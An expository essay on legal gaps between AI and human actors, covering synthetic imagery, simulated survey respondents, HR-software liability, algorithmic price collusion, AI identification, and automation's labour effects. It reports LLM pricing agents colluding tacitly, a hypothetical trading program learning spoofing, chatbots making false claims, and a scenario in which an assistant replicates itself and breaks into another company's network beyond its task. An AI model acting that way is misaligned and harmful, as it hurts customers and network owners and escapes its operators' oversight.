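The same argument about markets came up over child abuse imagery, which legislatures now often ban even without an identifiable victim. If prosecutors had to prove that a realistic image showed a real child, offenders could claim that a computer made it, and investigators would lose time looking for children who don't exist. Reports to the national tip line involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images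 that only appeared to show a minor, because it reached material that was neither obscene nor the product of abuse. The government had argued that virtual images sustain the trade in real ones. The Court replied that if the two were interchangeable, virtual images would drive out real ones, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children when fictional images would do. The Court was guessing how criminals would behave, and its reasoning doesn't cover AI images made from pictures of real victims. Congress passed a narrower ban in 2003.

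### Research without volunteers

US research ethics rules make a similar distinction. The Common Rule, shared by about twenty federal agencies, protects human subjects. It defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with the person, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses or generates. A language model told to answer a questionnaire as a 54-year-old nurse from Ohio isn't a living individual, so a study that questions a thousand such characters has no human subjects and the rule doesn't apply.

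A covered study with real volunteers may need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants against the value of the research. The researcher normally has to tell people what the study is for, how long it takes, what could go wrong and how their data will be protected. They must also be told that they are free to refuse or to stop. These duties are lighter for ordinary surveys, and most anonymous questionnaires for adults are exempt from full review, though universities usually want to confirm the exemption themselves. The rule doesn't require researchers to pay participants, but boards must guard against undue influence, which a very large payment might be.

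Suppose a university pays 1,000 people $12 an hour for a 15-minute survey, $3,000 in all, and a researcher spends four hours on ethics paperwork at $60 an hour. Simulating the respondents might cost $15 in computing. On these invented figures, the real survey costs $3,225 more. The law accounts for $240 of that, or about 7%, and the rest comes from paying people for their time. For a company testing product names, the law often adds nothing, because the Common Rule mainly binds federally funded research.

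The legal difference is much larger for studies that a board would delay or refuse. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks, and no board would approve that design today. In 2023 Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai ran a version with volunteers simulated by a language model and found broadly similar obedience. The simulation had the real benefit that nobody suffered. But the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's study, so it's hard to know whether the simulation predicted human behavior or repeated a famous result. A new experiment that no board would allow would have no human result to check the simulation against.

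### How well simulated answers match real ones

The most encouraging results for simulated participants concern average effects. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 US survey experiments, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' responses. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For studies not yet published when the model was trained, which it couldn't have memorized, the correlation was 0.90. The model tended to exaggerate the size of effects. It could help a researcher choose which of ten messages to test on real people, but the researcher shouldn't report its numbers as findings.

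Relationships within the data are less reliable. James Bisbee and colleagues, also in 2024, gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Study and asked how warmly each felt toward social and political groups. The averages came out close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little. When the team estimated how traits such as age or party relate to those feelings, 48% of the estimates from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different results three months later. A pollster could have used the simulated answers fairly safely to estimate the national average, but could have been badly misled about which voters were unusual.

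Simulations of particular people give mixed results. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then built an agent from each transcript. The agents matched their person's answers on the General Social Survey 69% of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the agents did 85% as well as the people themselves. Measured the same way, agents given only a person's demographic details scored 71%, so the interviews helped, but a good part of the match came from answers that are common in the population.

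In a harder test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of members of a US panel from hundreds of their earlier answers, then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answer and its person's averaged about 0.2. Squaring that gives 0.04, so the twins captured roughly 4% of the variation between people. The models in all of these tests are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But nothing in these tests suggests that a simulated person can yet stand in for a particular real one.

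Basing an agent on a real person to make it accurate also brings back the legal duty. Park's agents depended on interviews with living people, who had to agree to them, so a federally funded team copying the method would need consent too. The Common Rule may also cover later questions to the agent, because it applies to researchers who *generate* identifiable private information. If an agent correctly guesses that a named woman has had an abortion, the researchers have arguably generated such information about her, even though nobody asked her. As with digital replicas, the duty depends on a link to an identifiable person, so the rule stops applying if the researchers can't readily work out who she is.

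The Common Rule was never written mainly for the people who rely on a study's results, but they still need those results to be right. Peng and Toubia's team found that the twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. A clinic that used simulated interviews to design a service for poor patients would get less accurate information about the people it wanted to help, and no review board would have looked at the plan. Adding 100 real respondents as a check would cost $300 at the rates in the survey example. Those respondents would need checking too, because in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of online surveys' standard tests for careless or automated answers.

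## Laws that require an employer, an agreement or an intention

Consent and age-record rules don't apply when there is no real person in the image or the study. Other laws depend on who is acting and why. Discrimination law applies mainly to employers, price-fixing law to firms that agree with each other, and fraud law to people who intend to deceive. A program that does the same job may not be an employer, make an agreement or intend to deceive. The standard reply is that the company using the program is already liable, but the strength of that reply depends on the law.

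### Who pays when personnel software breaks the law

When a firm's software miscounts hours or rejects applicants unlawfully, the firm is liable as the employer, but the company that made the software usually isn't. In *The HR Software Loophole*, Tippett (2026) reviewed the lawsuits against such companies and found that they had escaped almost all liability for harm to workers.

One obstacle is the definition of an employer. Under federal wage law, courts ask who can hire and fire, supervise the work, set the pay and keep the records. In 2022 a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that UKG, which makes payroll software, was not a joint employer of a hospital's staff, because it had no power to hire, fire or supervise them.

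The employer can't easily pass the cost on to the software's maker either. In 1981 the Supreme Court refused to let Northwest Airlines recover from a union part of the $20 million it owed to underpaid flight attendants. The Court reasoned that Congress had passed the statutes to benefit employees and hadn't given employers a right to share the cost. Software contracts usually cap what the maker owes, and courts usually enforce the caps. Negligence claims also tend to fail, since courts in most states don't allow them for purely financial losses.

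A 2021 ransomware attack on UKG shows how these rules combine. For six weeks, thousands of employers couldn't see their workers' hours, so some repeated old paychecks or paid for scheduled shifts, and workers sued them for underpayment. When one of those employers, Aegis Senior Communities, tried to recover its costs from UKG, a court limited it to the service credits in its contract. UKG settled a suit over the data breach for $5 million, none of it for lost wages. By comparison, a jury awarded 33,000 workers at Providence, a hospital system, $230 million, about $7,000 each, over rounded hours and automatic break deductions, both features of UKG's software.

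An employer is liable for wrong hours whether its payroll clerk or its software makes the mistake, so these laws give it no reason to replace the clerk. The laws can favor software over an outside firm staffed by people, because temp agencies and professional employer organizations, which take over a client's personnel work, commonly count as employers under wage law. ADP was acting as a professional employer organization when its client Veritas, a staffing agency, failed to pay truck drivers overtime for five years while ADP's software raised no warning. ADP contributed $170,000, and a court let Veritas ask a jury to make ADP pay part of the remaining $1.5 million. If ADP had sold only software on the usual terms, Veritas would probably have got much less.

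Suppose a client with 1,000 workers has a 1% chance each year of a $1.5 million judgment. The expected loss is $15,000 a year, or $15 a worker. A firm that shares the liability has to put some of that into its price, while a software maker doesn't bear that cost and can leave it out. But the client still carries the risk, so the software is no cheaper for a client that counts it. A buyer that assumes, as Tippett thinks some do, that widely used software must be lawful will underestimate what the software costs.

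Tippett argues that changing any one of these doctrines would give makers a reason to fix their products. For example, courts could refuse to enforce the caps in payroll contracts. New York's highest court did something similar with a fire-alarm company's contract that limited damages to $250 or a tenth of the yearly fee. One reason was that safety rules showed a public interest in the company's work. In a review in *AI at Work*, Das Acevedo (2026) likes that the article relies on existing law instead of a new statute. One of the proposals would still require the Supreme Court to reconsider its 1981 decision.

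### Mobley v. Workday

The main exception to Tippett's pattern is a hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday. He was turned down for all of them, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found no support for calling Workday an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

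At the hearing, Lin had asked about a case in which a vendor secretly rejected everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday answered that the employers, who did not know about the rejections, would not be liable. If the statute did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The employers in Lin's example could still face a *disparate-impact* claim, which challenges the effect of a hiring practice whether or not anyone intended it. But each employer sees only its own applicants, and a flaw in one vendor's tool can get the same person rejected at one company after another. Suing the vendor is the only practical way to address all the rejections at once.

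The case has moved slowly, mostly in the plaintiffs' favor:

- In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday suggested that the group could number in the hundreds of millions, and she replied that the size was no reason not to notify them.
- In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination, as HR Dive (2026) reported.
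- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps to screen out people with disabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).
- In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

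No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions. The California ruling could leave a vendor with more liability than its customers. ASE, an employers' association, points out that a vendor based in the state may be liable under California law for rejections nationwide, including those by employers that the law doesn't cover, though an appeals court might disagree.

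It is less clear whether software makes discrimination harder to catch. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that it makes discrimination easier to catch, because an investigator can rerun a program under controlled conditions and measure its bias, which nobody can do with a manager's hunch. That helps only once someone suspects a problem, and many applicants don't know that software screened them, which is one explanation experts give for how few have sued. A tool can also pass an overall bias audit while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles, according to a study of 4 million applications described in HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. An employer that uses software is therefore probably less likely to be sued over any one rejection, but more likely to lose if an applicant gets access to the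 program.

### Dismissal by software in California

California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, covers existing employees. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must have a person corroborate the result, notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) has the full text. In a lawsuit, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, it must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, as Merchant notes.

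These duties apply only to decisions that software drives. A California manager who dislikes an employee can usually dismiss them without a second opinion or an explanation, as long as the reason isn't illegal. So here the law slightly favors the human manager over the AI substitute. Half an hour of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $30. The civil penalty for skipping the review is $500 per violation, and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees.

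The review may not be worth much more than $30, because the act lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse system counts a long bathroom break as idleness, a reviewer who checks the same log will see the same idle minutes. The act also leaves out rejected applicants, so it would not have helped Mobley. Nor does it stop an employer from giving the whole job to software.

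### High prices without an agreement

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows what economists call *tacit collusion*. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each one watches the other and expects a price cut to start a price war.

In a standard simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to make. If they compete normally, both charge about $1.47 and each earns about $22 a round. A single owner setting both prices would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 on each product. Suppose both sellers are somehow charging $1.92. One of them can cut its price to $1.66 and earn $41, but only until the other responds. If prices then fall to $1.47 for good, the price cutter gains about $7 once and loses about $11 in every later round. Any seller that values a dollar of profit in the next round at 40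 cents or more today will then keep its price at $1.92.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues put simple learning programs into this market. The programs knew nothing about it at first and couldn't communicate, but they usually ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from full collusion. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both prices gradually rose again. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the result was easy to dismiss as a curiosity.

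Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer removed that objection by using language models, which already know something about business. Two copies of GPT-4, now an old model, each set the price of one product for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to guide its later decisions. The researchers told each copy to maximize long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. They ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were lower with the set that reminded the model that a lower price sells more units. A phrase that a manager would hardly notice can therefore affect how much customers pay. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says the team claims to be the first to have tested this kind of collusion with language models.

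Two copies of one model are an easy case for collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines agents that differ, as they would at real companies. An impatient agent gains more from undercutting, which makes high prices harder to sustain. In the example above, a seller that valued the next round at only 30% of the current one would cut its price. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a field study of German gas stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

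The deploying company is not already liable in this case, but the law doesn't favor software either, since two human managers who silently matched each other's prices would not be liable. Software is better at this because it can check a rival's price all day and does not cut prices out of fear. Switching to software doesn't lower a firm's compliance costs or its risk of being caught, because silent matching is not an offense. But the firm may gain the profit from collusion, up to 51% more in the simulated market, without the meetings and emails that would make it a crime. That would be a far stronger reason to automate than any payroll tax, though only for the few jobs that involve setting prices.

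### State laws on pricing software

The new state laws mostly address a different problem, competitors using the same software. Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic pricing under fire*, the term covers technology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. New York and Connecticut focused on rent-setting software. Connecticut's penalties reach $1 million for a corporation and $100,000 for an individual, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026).

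Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* points out that AB 325 may not prohibit much that was legal before, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The law's bigger effect may be procedural, since it is meant to help plaintiffs get past an early motion to dismiss. That matters because courts have disagreed about whether sharing pricing software is automatically illegal or is judged by its effects, according to Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California*. AB 325 would not cover two shops whose separate programs have each learned not to start a price war.

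### Wrongs that depend on intention

To prove fraud, a victim generally has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and intended the victim to rely on it. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. *Spoofing*, a kind of market manipulation, is placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to make other traders think the price is about to move.

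Prosecutors can win these cases even when the trader used software. In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which he had done with a program. But Coscia had told a programmer what he wanted, and the programmer testified. If someone tells a program only to make money, and it learns without further instruction that large canceled orders move prices, no programmer can testify that anyone asked for spoofing. The pattern of orders proves little on its own, because honest traders cancel most of their orders too.

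Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards to the people behind a program, whom they regard as the responsible actors. A court could presume that an AI agent intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or it could ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing and supervising the agent. If a sales program made false promises, a court would ask whether a careful company would have tested for them and stopped them.

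Companies can already be held liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. So a company whose chatbot misleads a customer often has to compensate them, but it can avoid the punishment reserved for deliberate wrongdoing, such as prison or punitive damages.

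Using AI in place of a person may avoid defamation liability altogether. ChatGPT invented a claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding among other things that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or knew the claim was false. The case was already weak because the reporter who got the answer hadn't believed or published it.

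Using a chatbot can lower a company's chance of punishment even after someone discovers the falsehood, but this advantage shouldn't last. A chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a year and makes a false promise in one of every 1,000 makes about a hundred false promises a year. In the first month the company may be merely careless. After a year, managers who read the complaints and left the chatbot running look reckless, and recklessness is often enough to prove fraud. The company keeps its protection only if nobody reads the complaints, so under the present rules it can be better off not knowing. That is the best argument for an objective standard, which would make failing to check an offense in itself.

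An objective standard could also favor people over software. A salesman who repeats a false claim by honest mistake commits no fraud, but a company would face a stricter test if its software made the same claim. If that standard carried the full penalties for fraud, it would discourage firms from using programs that make fewer mistakes than their staff. The Constitution probably wouldn't allow a negligence test for speech about public figures anyway. Gervais and Nay propose factors that draw on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. These factors come closer to treating people and software equally, but they require a court to decide when a program's persistence amounts to a plan.

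### Finding out whose AI did it

All these approaches assume that someone can trace an act to a particular program and its owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes a story in which this assumption fails. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because it has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the one that approved the connection.

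Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects an AI's act to the humans responsible for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. *Thick* identification distinguishes individual AI agents as units with stable goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that did the harm. They think the law needs both, because agents will sometimes do harmful things that no owner ordered or could have prevented. Fining the owner won't change that behavior, but taking away money or computing power that the agent needs for its goals might, whether or not the agent is conscious.

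They propose the *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would need a secure digital certificate, which an AI manager could share with subordinate AIs in limited form. The certificate handles thin identification because it leads to the registered owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. For thick identification, the proposal relies on self-interest. An A-corp that gave its certificate to AIs with other goals would eventually go broke, because those AIs would spend its money. The surviving A-corps would act like coherent agents, with something to lose from a fine.

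The certificate works best for acts that need legal recognition, such as signing a contract or taking out a loan. Breaking into a network doesn't need legal recognition, so the agent in the story could have done it without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and propose legal mandates, but a mandate won't stop a criminal who runs a freely available model on a private computer.

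An A-corp might also have too little money to be punished effectively. If it has $10,000 and does $1 million of damage, its victims get a cent on the dollar unless they can also collect from the owners. People already use shell companies to avoid paying for damage. A minimum capital or insurance requirement would matter even more for A-corps, because software could set them up by the thousand.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan objects to legal personhood for AI in general. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she writes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace." An A-corp has human owners, which partly answers her objection. But owners of ordinary companies often know little about daily decisions.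 The directors and managers know more, and the AIs would take their places. Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, requires directors to be human.

Deployer liability mostly works without any of this when a business replaces its staff with AI agents. A call center runs its agents on its own accounts and keeps its own logs, and a customer who loses money knows which company to sue. Anonymity helps people who don't want to be found, such as someone running a swarm of scam agents from abroad. That person is less likely to be caught than someone running a room full of human scammers, any of whom might talk to the police.

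## Whether the gap speeds the replacement of workers

To show that the gap speeds the replacement of workers, a researcher would have to compare similar work under different legal burdens and find faster replacement where the burden on employing people is heavier. For example, the researcher could compare two call centers that answer the same kind of calls and can buy the same software, one of them in a state with a much higher minimum wage.

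Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how quickly AI replaces workers under different laws. Economists have studied how real differences in law affect automation, but mostly with older machines, and most of their research on AI and jobs doesn't compare laws.

### Minimum wages and machines before generative AI

The minimum wage makes a good test because states raise it at different times and it adds nothing to the cost of a machine. Grace Lordan and David Neumark's *People Versus Machines* (2018) used US survey data from 1980 to 2015, sorted jobs by how much of the work was routine, and compared states as their minimum wages diverged. A $1 rise lowered the share of low-skilled workers in automatable jobs by about 0.43 percentage points. Workers who had held such jobs were also more likely to end up unemployed or in a worse job. But the data can't show whether a machine took the work,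 because a higher minimum wage could also close a shop or send routine work abroad.

In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, J. Frank Li and colleagues matched imports of industrial robots to Census records of US manufacturers from 1992 to 2021. The data covered about 240,000 single-site firms, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. They counted a firm as a robot user from the time it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. The most convincing test compares firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but not a minimum wage. In that comparison, a 10% rise in the minimum wage was associated with an 8.4% rise in robot adoption.

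The 8.4% increase applies to a small number of factories. If 50 of every 1,000 would have bought robots anyway, a 10% rise in the minimum wage would take the total to about 54. But most factory workers earn more than the minimum, so the rise adds much less than 10% to a typical factory's wage bill. Robot purchases may therefore respond more strongly to each extra dollar of labor cost than 8.4% implies.

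Studies from other countries have found similar results. Lichtenberg mentions that medium and large firms in Turkey used more robots after the minimum wage rose 33.5% in 2016, and that studies in China and Germany had similar findings. Minimum-wage increases may also raise spending on ordinary computing. Dai and Qiu, in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, found that US workplaces added between $10,328 and $66,808 a year to their IT budgets in the first three years after a large state increase. Some of that money may have bought tools for the staff instead of substitutes for them.

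These results are the strongest support for the view that the gap speeds automation. They do not show that workers were displaced, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to the workers, and firms that buy robots sometimes grow. Robert Seamans, a member of the team, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful.

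Whether higher minimum wages reduce employment is a separate, much older dispute. Since April 2024, California has required fast-food chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide to pay $20 an hour. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimated the effect in 32 ways. For a 10% rise in average pay due to the rule, the estimates range from a 2.9% fall in employment to a 2.6% rise. Jeffrey Clemens and coauthors estimated that the rule eliminated 2.7% of the state's fast-food jobs, according to The Sling, a commentary site that disputes their work.

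Dube also found that the same 10% raise would cut the rate of worker departures by between 17% and 42%. A restaurant that trains fewer new cooks gets back part of what it pays in higher wages, so the pressure to automate can be weaker than the law's cost on paper suggests.

### Write-offs and factory jobs

If higher labor costs encourage automation, cheaper machines should too. A test of this came in 2001, when the United States began letting firms write off much of the cost of new equipment at once. Plants that would otherwise have spread their deductions over many years gained much more than plants whose equipment already had a fast schedule. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) compares the third of factories that gained most with the rest, using confidential Census data from 1997 to 2011. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the change.

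The favored plants invested 15.8% more and had 7.8% more capital by 2011. They also employed 9.5% more people than they would have if their employment had followed the same trend as the other plants'. Average earnings fell by 2.7%, mainly because the new hires were more often young or less educated, not because existing jobs paid less.

To explain this, Curtis and colleagues separated two effects. Cheaper equipment lowers a plant's costs, so the plant sells more and needs more of every input, 10% more by their estimate. Equipment can also take over some of the work. Employment of production workers rose by 11.5%, more than growth alone would explain, so the new machines seem to have needed operators. Employment of other staff, such as managers, engineers and clerks, rose by 8.1%, about two points less than growth alone would have produced. The machines or software apparently did a little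 of their work.

The investment response to the write-off was larger in plants where labor was cheaper, such as those without a union. If plants had used the write-off mainly to get rid of expensive workers, those with high labor costs should have responded most, so this result also makes it hard to read the policy as a subsidy for replacing people.

The comparison is between favored plants and other plants, so a job that moved from one factory to another would look like a gain. Curtis and colleagues checked for this with data on whole industries in each state and found similar effects. The reforms simulated by Acemoglu and colleagues point in the same direction, with write-offs adding jobs but at a high cost for each one.

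The larger doubt is whether factory equipment resembles AI. A stamping press needs someone to run it, while an AI customer-service agent that settles a problem by itself does not. The agent also already costs so much less than an employee that a tax break hardly changes the choice. The study's closest evidence of what AI might do is its figures for office and technical staff, which show a small amount of replacement masked by overall growth. With AI, the replacement could easily exceed the growth.

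### Dismissal rules push the other way

A dismissal rule costs a firm money when it replaces someone, so unlike a minimum wage it gives the firm a reason to wait.

Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) compared 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer robots where the law protected workers more strongly against dismissal. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), a European Commission working document, reports that strict employment protection goes with less use of AI across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The pattern is clearest in large established firms. It is weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganizing its staff, which makes sense if the cost of reorganizing holds firms back.

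The most detailed test is by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Eurostat survey of firms in 15 EU countries and 24 industries from 2021 to 2025 to ask whether strict dismissal rules hold AI back more in industries with high staff turnover, where firms run into those rules more often. This avoids comparing countries such as Italy and Denmark directly, which would mix up the effect of dismissal law with other differences between them. They found that strict rules did hold AI back more in those industries. When the combined measure of strictness and turnover was one standard deviation higher, AI adoption was about half a standard deviation lower. The estimate was slightly larger in 2025 alone, when adoption was rising fastest.

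The link between strict dismissal rules and the share of firms that used no AI at all was too weak to distinguish from chance. Strict rules therefore seem to limit how widely firms use AI more than whether they try it. This is only an association, and a country with strict dismissal rules may also have more cautious managers in its high-turnover industries for reasons unrelated to the law. The survey also measured AI adoption, not jobs.

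Cette and colleagues also find that, on average over 2021 to 2024, industries where more firms cited legal uncertainty, ethics or data protection as obstacles to using AI used less of it. By 2025 that link had disappeared, and the obstacles that mattered were a shortage of expertise, unsuitable data and incompatible systems. Heavier regulation of digital markets was still associated with less adoption, but they treat this result as only indicative because such regulation differs so little between EU countries.

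Some laws also keep people doing certain work, however cheap the software gets. Frazier gives the example of radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. AI can now do some of their tasks, but people must still do many of the others, partly for legal reasons.

### What the job data show since 2022

Evidence that AI is changing employment has become much stronger, but evidence about the law's part in it has not. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported on payroll records covering millions of US workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others, after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same fields had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the 13% gap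 had grown to 19%.

The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI barely touches, which suggests that a weak economy explains at least some of the decline. A 2026 brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes a softening US labor market in which employment in highly exposed occupations is fairly stable.

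These findings conflict less than they seem to, because total employment in an occupation can stay flat while firms stop hiring graduates and keep their experienced staff. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found this pattern across 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers.

Early buyers of Copilot were already larger and hiring faster than other firms, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. The study instead used the dates on which firms review their software contracts, which were set before Copilot existed. Firms whose reviews came soon after the launch tended to adopt it sooner, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans. After one year, adoption had cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, with the drop concentrated in junior jobs that consist mostly of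 coding. Adoption had no effect on how many people left or on total technical headcount.

Suppose a firm with 100 technical staff usually hires four people a quarter. A 29% cut in hiring leaves it about five people short after a year, which is easy to miss because headcount changes for many other reasons. Slow adjustment probably explains why the first studies found only modest effects, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

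French dismissal law may not explain the French pattern of less hiring but no fall in employment. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern among firms that employ a large share of America's programmers, and most American employers can dismiss people almost at will. Even where firing is easy, firms seem to prefer not replacing people who leave over firing people.

*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing legal systems. It applies the same method to large employers in the United States and in the European Union, where payroll taxes are generally higher and dismissal protection stronger. By October 2025, junior employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen 5.3% in the United States and 4.0% in the EU, relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firms. For entry-level workers, the declines were 3.1% in the United States and 3.2% in the EU.

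If the legal burden on employers had a large effect in one direction, these numbers should be further apart. But Europe's higher payroll taxes could speed replacement while its dismissal rules slow it, and the two could roughly cancel out. Some multinationals also appear on both sides of the sample, and a company with one global AI policy may apply it in both Ohio and Bavaria. The data come largely from online résumés and leave out small firms. Evidence from Finland is also inconclusive, since economists there found small effects that they couldn't distinguish from zero in the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

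Part of the American decline may be due to tax law rather than AI. From 2022 until Congress reversed the rule in 2025, US firms had to spread the deduction for software developers' pay over five years. That made developers more expensive at almost the same time as ChatGPT appeared. Controls for firm-wide shocks would not remove the effect, because it fell on one group of staff within each firm. But the tax rule can't explain falling employment among young customer-service workers or the pattern in France.

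### When dearer AI costs more jobs

In the simulated labor market in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, AI added most to unemployment when it cost as much as a person. If a price difference drove replacement, making AI more expensive should have slowed it.

In this model, a firm dismisses a worker if the saving over twelve periods exceeds a fixed cost of dismissal. With the wage set at 1 and the dismissal cost at 2, AI that costs 0.7 per period saves 3.6 and AI that costs 0.8 saves 2.4, so firms fire people in both cases. At 0.9 the saving is 1.2, and dismissals stop. Displacement still increases, because it happens through hiring instead of firing.

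When AI is more expensive, firms open fewer positions, but AI workers still fill many of them. Reducing the number of firms each AI worker applied to per period from five to one lowered the effect at equal cost only from 9.2 points to 8.5, because AI workers are always available, while people need time to find a vacancy.

How much AI raises unemployment depends on how much more firms can sell when their costs fall. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, it added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment if a 1% price cut raised sales by about 1.5%, but only 0.3 points if the same cut raised sales by about 8%.

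There are good reasons not to take the numbers literally:

- The model starts with 300 people and 200 positions, and unemployment after AI arrives is around 32%, which is worse than the Great Depression.
- Wages never change. A person who can't find work in this model never accepts lower pay to get it.
- The simulation tests AI costs only up to the human wage. Firms always choose the cheapest adequate applicant, so AI that cost more than a person would lose every opening that a suitable person applied for.

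Displacement probably rises with AI's price only until AI costs as much as human workers, and then falls, since AI that costs more than a position earns would get no work. The simulation varies only the price of AI, not the legal cost of hiring people. Cutting that legal cost would also narrow the gap while encouraging firms to grow, and nothing in these results suggests that it would eliminate jobs.

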